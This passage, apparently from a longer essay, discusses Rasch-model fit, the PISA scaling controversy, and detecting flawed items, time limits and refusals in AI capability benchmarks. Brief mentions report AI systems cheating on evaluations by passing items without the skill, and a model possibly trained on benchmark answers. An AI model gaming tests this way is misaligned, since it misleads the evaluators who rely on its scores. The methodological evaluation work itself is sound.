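Kreiner agrees with Rasch and is suspicious of such items for practical reasons. When an item discriminates too weakly, he suspects bad writing or a second latent scale. When it discriminates too strongly, he looks for dependence between answers. If question 7 reuses the answer to question 6, for example, anyone who gets question 6 right has an advantage on question 7, and both questions will seem to separate people more sharply than they do.

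### Did Rasch follow his own rule?

In the army case, Rasch blamed the test, as his rule requires, but he did not revise or remove any items. The recruits had long since answered them, so he made the old answers usable by adding the number of items each recruit had completed to the analysis. To predict an answer, he now needed working speed as well as ability and item easiness. This was like comparing only pendulum swings made at the same air pressure instead of pumping out the air.

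A sceptic could say, with some justification, that Rasch had added a variable until the model fitted, which the rule is supposed to prevent. But sorting recruits by speed was a better move than giving each item its own discrimination, because it could easily have failed. Sorting does not force the lines within each group to have a slope of 1, or the distances between them to agree from group to group. A separate discrimination for each item would have absorbed the unequal slopes, whatever their cause. Rasch also had a specific reason to suspect speed, since he had helped to cut the time limits.

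The regrouping doesn't settle how speed affects a recruit's accuracy. Suppose one recruit completes 10 items and solves 9, and another completes 18 and also solves 9. The army gives both a score of 9. An analysis that counts only the completed items gives the first recruit the higher ability, because he failed just one of the items he tried. But perhaps the second recruit rushed, and would have solved more of the early items at a slower pace. Rasch showed that the relative easiness of the items did not depend on speed, but he did not show that a recruit's accuracy would have stayed the same at a different speed. Finding that out would have required testing recruits again with more time.

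### The total score, reexamined

The army kept the test. *The Danish draft board's intelligence test, Børge Priens Prøve* (2009) reports that the draft board had been using it for over 50 years, and that more than forty studies had examined the test or related its scores to biological, social and health factors. But the board recorded only each man's total score, so no one can repeat Rasch's item-by-item check.

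*Assessment of cognitive ability at conscription for the Danish army* (Nielsen, Kreiner and Teasdale, 2020) examines whether the sum of the four subtest scores is a sufficient statistic for one common trait, using data on 9,491 people from two cohorts. The analysis relies on a model that Gustav Leunbach devised in 1976, which uses scores on whole tests rather than on individual items.

Duran Adroher, Kreiner and colleagues (2019), in *Test equating sleep scales*, explain how the model works. A person's chance of getting a score of x on a test is:

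P(score x) = ξˣγₓ / (the sum of the same expression over all possible scores)

Here ξ is the person's level of the trait, as before, and γₓ (gamma) is a number for each score x on that test. If the test fits the Rasch model, the gammas can be calculated from the easiness of the items. For the three items used earlier, with easiness 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the gamma for a score of 2 is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. Leunbach's model instead estimates the gammas directly from the scores, without requiring them to follow from item easiness.

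Take two very short subtests on which people can score 0, 1 or 2. Let the gammas for those scores be 1, 3 and 1 on subtest A, and 1, 2 and 2 on subtest B. If the scores on the two subtests are independent given the trait, people with a combined total of 2 should divide up as follows:

| Score on A | Score on B | Numerator | Share of those who total 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | ξ² × 1 × 1 | 1/9 |
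| 1 | 1 | ξ² × 3 × 2 | 6/9 |
| 0 | 2 | ξ² × 1 × 2 | 2/9 |

The trait level cancels out of the shares, as ability did in the Rasch model, so the total is a sufficient statistic for it. If A and B measured separate talents, more people than the model predicts would get both points from one subtest and none from the other.

Duran Adroher and colleagues check for this by comparing the whole table of scores with the one the model predicts, testing whether the two scores correlate as strongly as predicted, and counting the people whose two scores differ significantly. About 5% of the sample should differ this much by chance alone.

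Subtest B also shows why a total can pass this check when the items would fail Rasch's. If B's two items fit the Rasch model, their easinesses would add up to 2 (the gamma for a score of 1) and multiply to 2 (the gamma for a score of 2). This is impossible, because two positive numbers that add up to 2 have a product of at most 1. Perhaps solving one item gives away part of the other. The total of A and B is still a sufficient statistic, even though B's items cannot fit the Rasch model.

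Nielsen and colleagues found only weak evidence against Leunbach's model in the army data, and they conclude that the army is justified in using a single total score. With nearly ten thousand people, even small departures from a model tend to show up, so any departure here is probably small. One subtest seemed to work differently across the samples, but too slightly to matter in practice.

Rasch found that the *items* of two subtests did not fit, while the new result concerns the subtest totals, so both findings can be true. They also concern different traits. Rasch wanted to measure ability, and speed interfered. Nielsen and colleagues point out that the test counts correct answers within 45 minutes, so they call the trait "cognitive efficiency" rather than pure cognitive ability. They left the test and the recruits' answers unchanged and made a different claim about what the total measures.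 That claim may be good enough for an army that wants people who think quickly as well as correctly, but it would not be for a researcher who wanted to know how well slow, careful people reason.

The result is harder to reconcile with Rasch's advice to keep arithmetic and analogies apart, since the army's total combines number sequences with verbal analogies and still passes. But Leunbach's check may not distinguish related traits well. Duran Adroher and colleagues applied it to pairs of sleep questionnaires, some about disturbed sleep and others about the effects of poor sleep on daily life. Of the 16 pairs they compared directly, 15 passed, and pairs about the same aspect of sleep fitted no better than pairs about different aspects. They take this as a sign that all the questionnaires reflect one broader trait, but it could also mean that the check passes pairs of scales that a doctor would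 want to keep separate.

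## Arguments for and against keeping the model fixed

Rasch could blame the army test because he knew what had gone wrong with it. Testers often find misfit without finding a cause. They then have to decide whether to drop items that look good or use a model that fits them.

This became a public dispute in Britain in the 1970s, when the government wanted to know whether school standards were rising or falling. According to Panayides, Robinson and Tymms in *The Assessment Revolution that has passed England by*, testing the science curriculum alone would have taken an estimated 36 hours, so each pupil could sit only a small part. Bruce Choppin, who led the work, hoped to use the Rasch model to put all the parts on one scale and compare results from year to year. The statistician Harvey Goldstein objected that the model did not suit educational tests. After two official seminars, in 1980 and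 1981, the government's testing unit stopped using the model to track standards. Panayides and colleagues think the unit gave in to pressure. In his reply to their article, *Rasch measurement*, Goldstein says Choppin's side "had a weak case and essentially lost the argument".

### The case for a fixed model

Benjamin Wright, whose group in Chicago extended Rasch's work, and David Andrich regard specific objectivity as a requirement of measurement, and the Rasch model as that requirement written as an equation. In their view, answers that don't fit the model don't meet the requirement, and a more flexible equation can't fix that, so the tester should look for better items. Wright wrote, in a passage that Panayides and colleagues quote, that if measurement is the aim, "nothing can be gained by chasing extra item parameters".

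On this view, misfit is an anomaly worth investigating. For example, *Diagnosing a 12-Item Dataset of Raven Matrices* (Partchev, 2020) examines data from 499 French undergraduates who attempted twelve visual puzzles arranged from easy to hard. The first puzzle did not fit the model. It was harder than expected, and many students chose the same wrong answer. Partchev guessed that the students had been given no practice puzzles and had used the first one for practice, and he later confirmed this. A model with an extra parameter for guessing estimated the guessing on that puzzle at zero, which would not have helped anyone find the cause.

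Adding a discrimination parameter to the model can hide a flawed question. Suppose some of the best pupils get a question wrong because it is ambiguous, so that its discrimination is 0.4 when the other questions have a discrimination of about 1. The two-parameter model gives the question less weight and then fits well, and nobody rewrites the question. An analyst who reads the list of discriminations will still see the 0.4, but a good overall fit gives the analyst less reason to read it.

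There is a practical argument as well. Panayides and colleagues cite a calculation of how many test takers an analyst needs to estimate an item's difficulty to a given precision. The Rasch model needed about 2,500, the two-parameter model about 7,500, and a three-parameter model that allows for guessing about 67,000. (Few AI evaluations have even 2,500 test takers.)

The rule allows a test to fit the model imperfectly. Linacre (2000), in *Historic Misunderstandings of the Rasch Model*, says that no set of items ever has exactly equal discriminations, and that similar ones are enough. He cites the British Ability Scales, a set of tests for children built with the Rasch model, as a success. Even a textbook that described the model as discredited in British education said that these scales had proved robust in clinical use. Their developer, Colin Elliott, thought that many doubts about the model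 came from applying it to tests that were not designed to fit it.

### The weighing-scale analogy

The argument for a fixed model is easiest to accept for a physical instrument. If a kitchen scale shows 500 grams for a bag of flour in the morning and 540 in the afternoon, the cook blames the scale rather than adopting the implausible theory that flour weighs more in the afternoon, even though that theory would fit both readings perfectly.

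The analogy holds when testers can tell that the instrument is at fault. The cook can check the scale by weighing the same bag on another one. Similarly, a tester can identify a wrong answer key, or a program that marks correct answers as failures, without referring to the model. The analogy also allows for an extra parameter. If the scale drifts with temperature, its maker can measure the temperature and correct for it, much as Rasch corrected for working speed.

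The argument for keeping the model fixed is weaker when the items partly define what is being measured. Removing every geometry question from a mathematics test changes what "mathematics" means in the results, whereas throwing away a broken scale doesn't change what weight is. Mathematical ability also has no independent standard, like the standard kilogram for mass, that could settle whether the geometry questions were faulty or the pupils had different strengths.

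### Goldstein's objections and the replies

Goldstein's most general complaint is that the rule reverses normal statistical practice. Statisticians normally develop models of increasing complexity until they can describe the data, whereas the Rasch school comes "dangerously close" to requiring the data to fit a model chosen beforehand. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, reply that all scientists arrange to get the data they need. A census bureau, for example, writes its questions to produce the answers it wants to count. Linacre accepts that a theory must give way to valid data that contradict it, but only if the data "cannot be coerced" to conform, a condition close to what worried Goldstein. The census comparison justifies writing good questions in advance, but it is a weaker defence of deleting a question afterwards only because it did not fit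 the model.

Goldstein also rejects the requirement that items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. *The Rasch Model Still Does Not Fit* (Goldstein and Blinkhorn, 1982) gives the example of a test that mixes "new" and "traditional" mathematics. Children who have studied more of one will find different questions hard from children who have studied more of the other. Linacre answers, much as Wright did with his vocabulary test, that if the order varied, nobody could say that division is harder than addition without adding "for people at such-and-such ability level". That would be a real loss, but it shows only why a fixed order would be useful. Goldstein's point was that children taught in different ways may not have one.

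Another objection is that how well a model fits the data does not establish that it is the right one. Goldstein and Blinkhorn cite an example in which another model with one latent scale fitted the answers as well as Rasch's did but gave individuals very different ability estimates. The Rasch model and the two-parameter model can even rank people differently, as the earlier example of weighted sums showed. In a small sample, the differences in discrimination that cause this could easily be missed.

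This objection can also support the Rasch model. If several models fit equally well, the analyst has to choose between them on other grounds, and one reasonable ground is that the sum score is sufficient under the Rasch model. Partchev adds that differences in discrimination tend to cancel out when a test has even a modest number of items, though this is less reassuring for very short tests.

Good fit does not prove that a test has one dimension either. In the earlier test of ten biology items and ten hacking items, with the same success rates of 73% and 27%, suppose half the AI systems are strong in biology and half in hacking. Because the two halves mirror each other, every item has the same success rate within any group of systems with the same sum score. All twenty items would pass Rasch's graphical check, even though the test measures two things.

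To discover this, the tester has to look at pairs of items. If every system had an even chance on every item, it would solve both items in any pair 25% of the time. The systems actually solve both items in a biology pair about 30% of the time, but both items in a pair with one from each subject only about 20% of the time. Linacre concedes that two balanced dimensions can look like one at first, but says that good practice now includes checking the *residuals*, the differences between observed answers and predicted chances of success. Here the residuals for the biology items would rise and fall together, which is the pattern the check is designed to detect.

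A weak test of fit can miss even individual bad items. Goldstein and Blinkhorn cite a comparison in which a common test flagged 16% of items on average and a more sensitive one flagged 69%. Linacre replies that the fault is in the test of fit, not the model, and that analysts can use a better test. This is true, but the better test also leaves them with far more items to repair or remove.

I find no equally good answer to the objection about content.

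Goldstein and Blinkhorn imagine a test of algebra and geometry in which one subject has far more items than the other. Items on the less represented subject will tend to misfit the model, so deleting the misfits would remove that subject from the test, whether or not its questions were good.

The mix of items can change who scores higher on a test, even if nobody deletes any items. Suppose one pupil solves 60% of algebra items and 40% of geometry items, and another solves 45% and 50%. On a test with equal numbers of each, the first pupil scores higher, with 50% to the second's 47.5%. If three-quarters of the items are geometry, the second scores higher, with 48.75% to the first's 45%. Someone has to choose the mix, because a model cannot determine it.

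Rasch would probably have agreed with the diagnosis. Panayides and colleagues quote him as saying in 1969 that he did not expect his model "to hold at all" for items from different fields of mathematics. Linacre's remedy, which they also quote, is to divide the data into meaningful subsets that each fit the model. Pupils then get separate algebra and geometry scores, which may be the most informative result. But a school that wants one mathematics grade still has to decide how much each subject should count.

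### The sum score as an agreed rule

Ivailo Partchev, who works at the Dutch testing institute Cito, keeps the Rasch model for a different reason. He writes in *My (more or less coherent) views on model fit* that he wants to grade an exam rather than explain it. Pupils, teachers and examiners have agreed that the number of correct answers is a reasonable way to grade it, and the Rasch model suits him because it is consistent with that agreement. He needs a model only when an exam has more than one version.

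*Equating* means adjusting scores from different versions of a test so that they can be compared. Suppose version A has 30 items, ten each of easiness 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and each item in version B is half as easy as the corresponding item in version A. A pupil of ability 2 can expect to solve 15 items on version A but only about 10 on version B. An examiner who sets the pass mark at 15 for version A should therefore set it at about 10 for version B. To estimate how much harder version B is, the examiner needs a link between the versions, such as items that appear in both.

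Partchev still uses misfit for quality control. If success on an item is unrelated to the sum score, the item is badly written, and if the relation is negative, the answer key is wrong. He is content to keep items that discriminate more sharply than the model predicts, whereas Rasch wanted to revise or remove them. His 2020 article also compares exams to tennis, where 374 pages of rules fix the scoring before the match. Using a two-parameter model is close to deciding the scoring afterward, because the analyst usually estimates how much each item counts from the answers.

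This position avoids much of the philosophical dispute, since it doesn't require the sum score to measure a single quantity. But it depends on an agreement about how to score the items, and nobody has agreed that correctly answering a question about viruses and breaking into a computer network should each earn one point towards a system's dangerousness.

### The PISA trial

The largest practical trial of these arguments is PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs it to compare the reading, mathematics and science of 15-year-olds in different countries. Like Choppin, PISA cannot compare raw totals, because students answer different sets of items. According to the OECD's *PISA 2015 Technical Report* (2017), PISA used the Rasch model, with an extension for partly correct answers, from 2000 to 2012.

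Svend Kreiner, a former student of Rasch, and Karl Bang Christensen reanalysed the reading results from 2006. They looked for *differential item functioning*, which means that an item is harder in one country than in another for students of equal ability. Tes' *Is Pisa fundamentally flawed?* (2013), an article in a British education magazine, reports that Kreiner could not find two items that worked in exactly the same way across all 56 countries. He also found that a country's rank depended heavily on which group of reading items he used. Tes gives these ranges:

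| Country | Highest rank | Lowest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2 | 25 |
| Denmark | 5 | 37 |
| Japan | 8 | 40 |
| United Kingdom | 14 | 30 |

Andreas Schleicher, then the OECD's deputy director for education, replied in an article reprinted in ScienceGuide's *Rankings en verschillen* (2013). He objected that Kreiner and Christensen had used only one of the 13 test booklets, and as few as 250 students in some countries. Small samples of students and items do make ranks vary by chance. Schleicher also pointed out that PISA already published a range of ranks for each country. According to Tes, the OECD placed the United Kingdom between 19th and 27th for reading in 2009, a narrower range than Kreiner's for 2006 but still imprecise.

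Schleicher's other argument was that the difficulty of items should vary between countries. Students who spend more time on algebra will do better on algebra questions, and a test without such differences would cover only the "stale, lowest common denominator" of what schools teach. Kreiner (2013), in *Pisa protestations ring hollow*, welcomed this as an admission that PISA's scores rested on a "nonsense model", because the Rasch model does not allow this variation. He added that PISA's technical reports described how the model was tested but did not give the results.

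Kreiner was right that the variation contradicts the model, and Schleicher was right that a test without it would leave out things worth knowing. But if countries have different strengths, their ranks must depend partly on the mix of items, just as the two pupils' ranks did. A larger pool of items makes the ranks more stable, but they still depend on the mix the test's designers choose.

### PISA changes its model

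In 2015, PISA moved away from the Rasch model, and its technical report lists Kreiner and Christensen's work among the criticisms that preceded the change. Analysts first fitted the Rasch model to items carried over from earlier rounds, and gave an item its own discrimination parameter if it fitted poorly. If an item behaved differently in one country, they could give it separate parameters for that country. They still excluded about a dozen items for reasons such as technical faults or very weak relations with the total score.

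Separate discriminations would not have answered Kreiner's main criticism, since an item can discriminate equally well everywhere and still be harder in Denmark. The country-specific parameters deal with that. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for Measurement Bias*, write the chance of success as:

P(solved) = exp(aθ + d + γ) / (1 + exp(aθ + d + γ))

Here a is the item's discrimination, θ is the student's ability, d is the item's general easiness on the logarithmic scale, and γ (gamma) is an adjustment for one country. With a = 1, d = 0 and θ = 0, a student has a 50% chance of solving the item in a country where γ is 0, and a 33% chance where γ is −0.7.

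Better fit cannot distinguish an adjustment shared by every item from a difference in average ability. Suppose students in one country do worse on every item by the same amount. Their average ability may be 0.7 lower, or every item may be 0.7 harder for them than for equally able students elsewhere. Both explanations predict the same answers. Ouyang and colleagues choose between them by assuming that most of the adjustments are zero, which they defend by noting that experts review the items for fairness. The assumption is sensible, but it comes from outside the data, much like the Rasch school's insistence on good items.

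Changing the model also involves judgement, because PISA's analysts have to decide how much misfit justifies an adjustment. They use a measure of the gap between observed and predicted success rates. Ouyang and colleagues report that the cut-off on this measure fell from 0.3 in 2015 to 0.12 in 2022, and that the technical reports did not clearly explain why.

Changing the model is also sometimes similar to changing the test. Tes reports that in 2006 PISA deleted eight of its 28 reading items from the analysis in some countries. Under the newer method, such an item stays in the analysis and gets its own parameters. The OECD says the item no longer counts towards the international comparison for that country, but still makes the country's own estimate more precise. For ranking countries, this has largely the same effect as deleting the item.

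### How much the choice of model mattered

The change of model probably made little difference to most countries' average scores. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA fundamentally flawed because of the scaling methodology used?* (2019) describes rescoring PISA 2015 in several ways, such as weighting the items differently or ignoring questions that students did not reach. Most correlations between countries' original and new scores were around 0.99. If country averages have a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.99 still leaves typical discrepancies of about 3.5 points, which is enough to swap neighbours in a league table but not to move a country from near the top to near the bottom.

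*On the Choice of the Item Response Model for Scaling PISA Data* (Robitzsch, 2022) compares 11 models on the 2009 PISA results from 26 countries. On a scale with a standard deviation of 100 points, the highest and lowest estimates of a country's average reading score differed by 2.4 points on average. The difference was smallest for Sweden (0.3 points) and largest for Japan (7.7). The choice of model added about a quarter as much uncertainty to these averages as the sampling of students did, and 84% as much to the score that separates the top tenth of a country's students from the rest. The choice of model therefore matters more for measuring the strongest test takers than for measuring the average.

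These results are consistent with Kreiner's large shifts in rank, because he changed the items, while the other researchers mostly kept the items and changed the model. Together, the studies suggest that the choice of items can affect country averages much more than the choice of model.

Robitzsch also questions whether better fit is a good reason to abandon the Rasch model. Some three-parameter models fitted the PISA data better than the two-parameter model did, so PISA would have to adopt one of those if it chose models by fit. He prefers to weight all items equally, even when the Rasch model fits badly, because the test's designers had already decided how much of each topic to include.

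*Monitoring Countries in a Changing World*, by Zwitser, Glaser and Maris, extends this idea by defining reading ability as performance on a large, fixed set of items. It uses models only to estimate how students would have answered the items they were not given. The model can differ between countries because the set of items, rather than the model, defines what is being compared. This method fitted the PISA reading data better than the one PISA used at the time, and the two produced nearly identical country rankings.

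### Which arguments depend on the purpose

Andrich (2004), in *Controversy and the Rasch model*, explains the dispute as a clash between incompatible paradigms, in the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's sense. That may describe the disagreement between Wright and Goldstein, but it does not explain the PISA dispute, in which both sides used Rasch's model and disagreed about how much misfit they could tolerate. Much of the wider dispute arises because people want different things from a test.

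The case for keeping the model fixed is strongest when a tester wants to measure one narrow skill repeatedly and can write new items to replace those that don't fit. It is weaker for a survey that has to cover a whole curriculum, because the tester cannot drop a topic just for not fitting the scale. Partchev's argument depends on people accepting a scoring rule in advance. A researcher who wants to understand how people answer questions has good reason to add parameters, because the goal is then to describe the data.

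Some of the arguments apply to any test, whatever its purpose. Good fit does not prove that there is a single latent scale, and a more flexible model can fit the data without showing why the simpler one failed. Models that fit about equally well can rank individuals differently. Removing an item because it misfits can change what the test covers, even if the remaining items form a perfect scale.

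The last of these is especially serious for dangerous-capability evaluations, because testers cannot freely choose the subject matter. A developer whose safety policy covers both cyberattacks and biological weapons has to test for both, whether or not the two sets of results agree.

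## Finding and repairing misfitting items in AI benchmarks

Deleting a misfitting item can remove part of the subject from the test, so a tester should first find out what is wrong with the item. In AI benchmarks the cause is often mundane, such as a wrong answer key or a time limit that was too short. Many benchmarks contain thousands of items that nobody has checked since publication, and reviewers can use the results to decide which items to read first.

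### Flagging suspicious items

The analyst takes a table with a row for each AI system and a column for each item, and checks how each item's results relate to those of the other items. If all the items measure a single ability, systems that solve one item should be more likely to solve any other. An item that correlates negatively with the rest of the test is therefore suspect. An expert then reads it and decides whether to keep, revise or remove it.

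Here are invented results for 100 systems. Item L has a wrong answer key, and items J and K are sound.

| Pair | Solve both | Solve only J | Solve only the other | Solve neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J and K | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 | about 0.4 |
| J and L | 15 | 45 | 25 | 15 | about −0.4 |

The correlation between two items is positive if the number that solve both, multiplied by the number that solve neither, is greater than the product of the two middle columns, and negative if it is smaller. For J and K the products are 1,200 and 200, so the correlation is positive. For J and L they are 225 and 1,125, so it is negative. One negative pair does not show which item is at fault, but if L also correlates negatively with most other items and J does not, the expert should read L.

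Truong and colleagues compute three statistics of this kind for each item: its average correlation with the other items, its combined covariance with them compared with what chance would produce, and its correlation with the sum score. If the sum score is sufficient, the Rasch model holds, and none of the three should be negative except by chance.

Ordinary correlations are misleading when one item is much harder than the other. Suppose 90 of 100 systems solve an easy item, 10 solve a hard one, and those 10 all solve the easy one too. The order is perfect, yet the correlation is only 0.11. The *tetrachoric correlation* deals with this by assuming that a normally distributed quantity lies behind each answer, with success above some cut-off, and estimating how strongly those quantities correlate. (It has its own problem, which is that it becomes unstable when one of the four counts is zero,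 as it is here.)

The correlation with the sum score can also mislead, because the item is part of the sum. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) instead correlates each item with the score on all the other items. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, one item had a correlation of 0.84, while two others had correlations close to zero or negative. Some systems that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on those two.

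All these checks require much less than the Rasch model does. An item with a discrimination of 0.4 would pass in a test where the others have a discrimination of 1, since success on it still rises with ability. Items that measure two different skills would also pass if systems good at one tend to be good at the other. When such a check finds bad items, this supports suspecting the test first, as Rasch did, but not his stricter requirement that all items discriminate equally.

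### Fifty suspects from each of nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues applied the procedure to results from HELM, a public leaderboard of AI systems.

| Benchmark | Content | Systems | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 90 | 997 |
| MMLU High School Mathematics | Multiple-choice mathematics | 79 | 271 |
| AIR-Bench | Safe handling of harmful requests | 41 | 5,693 |
| ThaiExam | Thai school and investment exams | 40 | 560 |
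| MedQA | Medical board exams | 91 | 998 |
| MMLU Clinical Knowledge | Multiple-choice medicine | 79 | 252 |
| MMLU Professional Medicine | Multiple-choice medicine | 79 | 261 |
| OpenbookQA | Questions that need common sense | 91 | 500 |
| MMLU, five subjects | Chemistry, econometrics, computer security, abstract algebra, US foreign policy | 79 | 565 |

For each benchmark, the researchers used tetrachoric correlations to pick the 50 most suspicious items for review. Two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, a native speaker checked the Thai ones, and an AIR-Bench author checked that benchmark. The paper's highest result among the nine benchmarks was 84%, with clear flaws in 42 of the 50 items. A Stanford University news article (2025) instead gives 84% as the result across all nine.

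The reviewers sorted the flaws into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading errors. In one GSM8K question, Ezra reads 150 more books, but it is unclear whether Ahmed kept reading too. An econometrics answer key defines a parsimonious model as one that "Includes too many variables", the opposite of what the term means. On another GSM8K question, the grading program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Copying items from their original source broke some of them, including one that refers to "question 21" of an exam that the benchmark does not include.

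Errors like these can change a ranking. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place after GSM8K was revised. It could jump that far partly because the best systems now solve nearly every GSM8K problem, so a few bad items can decide their order. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of the 997 items as flawed, and an expert guided by the new procedure found 16 more.

AIR-Bench is the closest of the nine to a dangerous-capability evaluation, though it tests whether a system responds safely rather than whether it could do harm. One flawed item asks, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming businesswoman, using the word "bird" for her. Systems that missed the slang wrote about birds and scored better because their stories contained no offensive stereotype of a woman, so a high score on this item partly reflects failure to understand the question. On another item, the grader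 passed any answer that mentioned consulting a professional, whatever else it contained.

### What the statistics miss

The 84% figure measures how many of the flagged items were flawed, not how many flawed items the method found. Fifty items is a fifth of MMLU Clinical Knowledge but less than 1% of AIR-Bench, where thousands of items went unread. On GSM8K, none of the three statistics found all 88 known flaws, and each flagged a somewhat different set.

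Reviewers can also find flaws without statistics. Truong and colleagues separately checked the first 100 GSM8K questions and found that about 30 were flawed as HELM graded them. Nearly all of those had grading errors, which the earlier reviewers had not looked for. When Truong's team gave OpenAI's o1 model the question, the answer key and some sample answers, 98% of the items it flagged were flawed. For grading errors, having an AI system read the answers may work at least as well as calculating correlations.

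The method is also limited by the number of systems tested. A human exam may have tens of thousands of test takers, but AI benchmarks often have results for fewer than 100 systems, many with similar training data and designs. If the systems all share a misconception, a wrong answer key can appear correct. Truong and colleagues found that their flags became more accurate as they added more systems from more organisations, and they recommend 60 to 80 systems from at least ten organisations. AIR-Bench and ThaiExam fell short of that, and a dangerous-capability evaluation that compares two or three models cannot use the method.

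No single statistic is best at finding flawed items on every benchmark. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) measured how often each statistic ranks a randomly chosen flawed item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would score 0.5. On high-school mathematics, their own measure of how well items predict each other scored 0.91, against 0.79 for an item's correlation with the rest of the test and 0.71 for the discrimination parameter of the two-parameter model. On the five MMLU subjects, the correlation with the rest of the test scored 0.87, slightly higher than the 0.86 for their measure.

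A more flexible model can also help find bad items, which is close to what Rasch wanted and complicates his school's complaint that extra parameters hide them. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) analysed 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 systems and a model with four parameters per item. One parameter is a ceiling, the success rate of an arbitrarily able system. They fitted each item once with the ceiling at 100% and once with it at zero. If zero fitted better, the ablest systems were consistently rejecting the official answer, probably because it was wrong. Reviewers, mostly AI systems rather than human experts, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels.

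They also found that one leading model's choices matched the wrong labels 78% of the time on preference benchmarks, where a system has to pick the better of several responses. The rate for similar models was 38%. The model may have been trained on the benchmark's answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that kind of test.

Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 items on which all the ordinary language models gave the same answer, because an item that every system solves, or that none does, has no correlation with anything. This matters a good deal for dangerous-capability evaluations, where often no system solves the hardest items, as happened with Irregular's Elite challenges. In a table of results, an impossible task with a broken grader looks the same as a very hard one. The tester has to run a known solution to tell them apart.

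### Faults in how a test is run

Rasch's army test went wrong because of its time limits, and AI testers can make the same mistake. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. An agent is a model with its *harness*, the software that gives the model tools. Even after they repaired the faulty tasks, more than half of all failed attempts ran out of time. With the model GPT-5.4, one harness scored about 20 percentage points below another, and a longer time limit closed the gap. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, a longer limit reduced a 30-point gap to 5 points.

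Much of the apparent difference in capability was therefore a difference in speed. Confusing the two could be a serious error in a dangerous-capability evaluation, since an attacker often has time to wait.

Limits on memory and processing power have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource allowances. The computing setup caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest allowance and 0.5% with no cap. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap than under the strictest allowance. Tripling the strictest allowance removed most of the crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose as the model succeeded with methods that needed the extra memory, such as installing large software packages.

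Anthropic recommends a limit loose enough to prevent accidental crashes but not so loose that scores rise. At least for comparing coding models, this reasonably separates repairing a test from changing what it measures. A tester who wants to know the worst a well-funded attacker could do should probably set a looser limit.

Testers also limit *tokens*, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limits on seven benchmarks, and the results varied widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 11.9 points. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large limit added 0.3 points. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million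 tokens.

Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so a tight limit can hide progress from one generation to the next. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at a range of budgets instead of just one. Other details of the procedure, such as feedback, also affect results. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether each submitted answer was correct, and 8.3 when they did not.

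A tester can look for this problem by counting how many failed attempts ended at the token limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) did this on Cybench, another set of hacking challenges. One model had reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. Another had done so in only 19%, since it tended to give up early. The higher figure does not prove that the first model needed more tokens, because a model that keeps repeating the same steps will reach any limit. Further analysis suggested that the limit was not that model's main problem.

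### Refusals and broken tools

If the tester wants to know what a system can do, a refusal is a fault in how the test was administered. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three biology tasks with possible security implications. On the most sensitive one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused none. If the tester counted refusals as failures, the older model would appear to have a dangerous skill that the more advanced models lacked. This could produce the reversal on item 3 in the invented table at the beginning.

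Liu and colleagues correct their scores for refusals, and mark a result as low-confidence if the model refused at least half of the attempts. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refused Cybench attempts as failures and reports the refusal rate separately. If a system refuses six of ten attempts and solves three of the other four, it scores 30% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the tester leaves them out. The higher figure is a fair estimate of capability only if the refused attempts would have been no harder than the rest. No correction can help if the system refuses every attempt. The proper repair is to test a version of the model without its safeguards, as AISI did with Zero Energy, though outside testers need the developer's cooperation to do this.

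Broken tools are harder to notice, because a tool that fails for every system makes the item look difficult. Correlations may show nothing unusual, so somebody has to read the *transcripts*, the records of what each system did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faults in the agents' tools. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, uses AI-assisted transcript review to find cheating, where a system passes an item without the skill the item was meant to test.

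### Repairing items instead of deleting them

Terminal-Bench shows how much of a benchmark testers can save by repairing items. Its designers reviewed the tasks extensively before release, but within months users filed more than 50 reports of defects. Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents examine the reports, tasks and transcripts and propose repairs, which human maintainers accepted or rejected. The team also reran the reference solutions to check that each task could still be solved.

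They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. In 57% of the defective tasks, the instructions and the grading program did not match. In 43%, the task depended on something that had changed since release, such as a software package or website, and in 29%, the computing resources were inadequate. Some tasks had more than one defect. One grading program required a database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions had not mentioned, so they added the requirement to the instructions.

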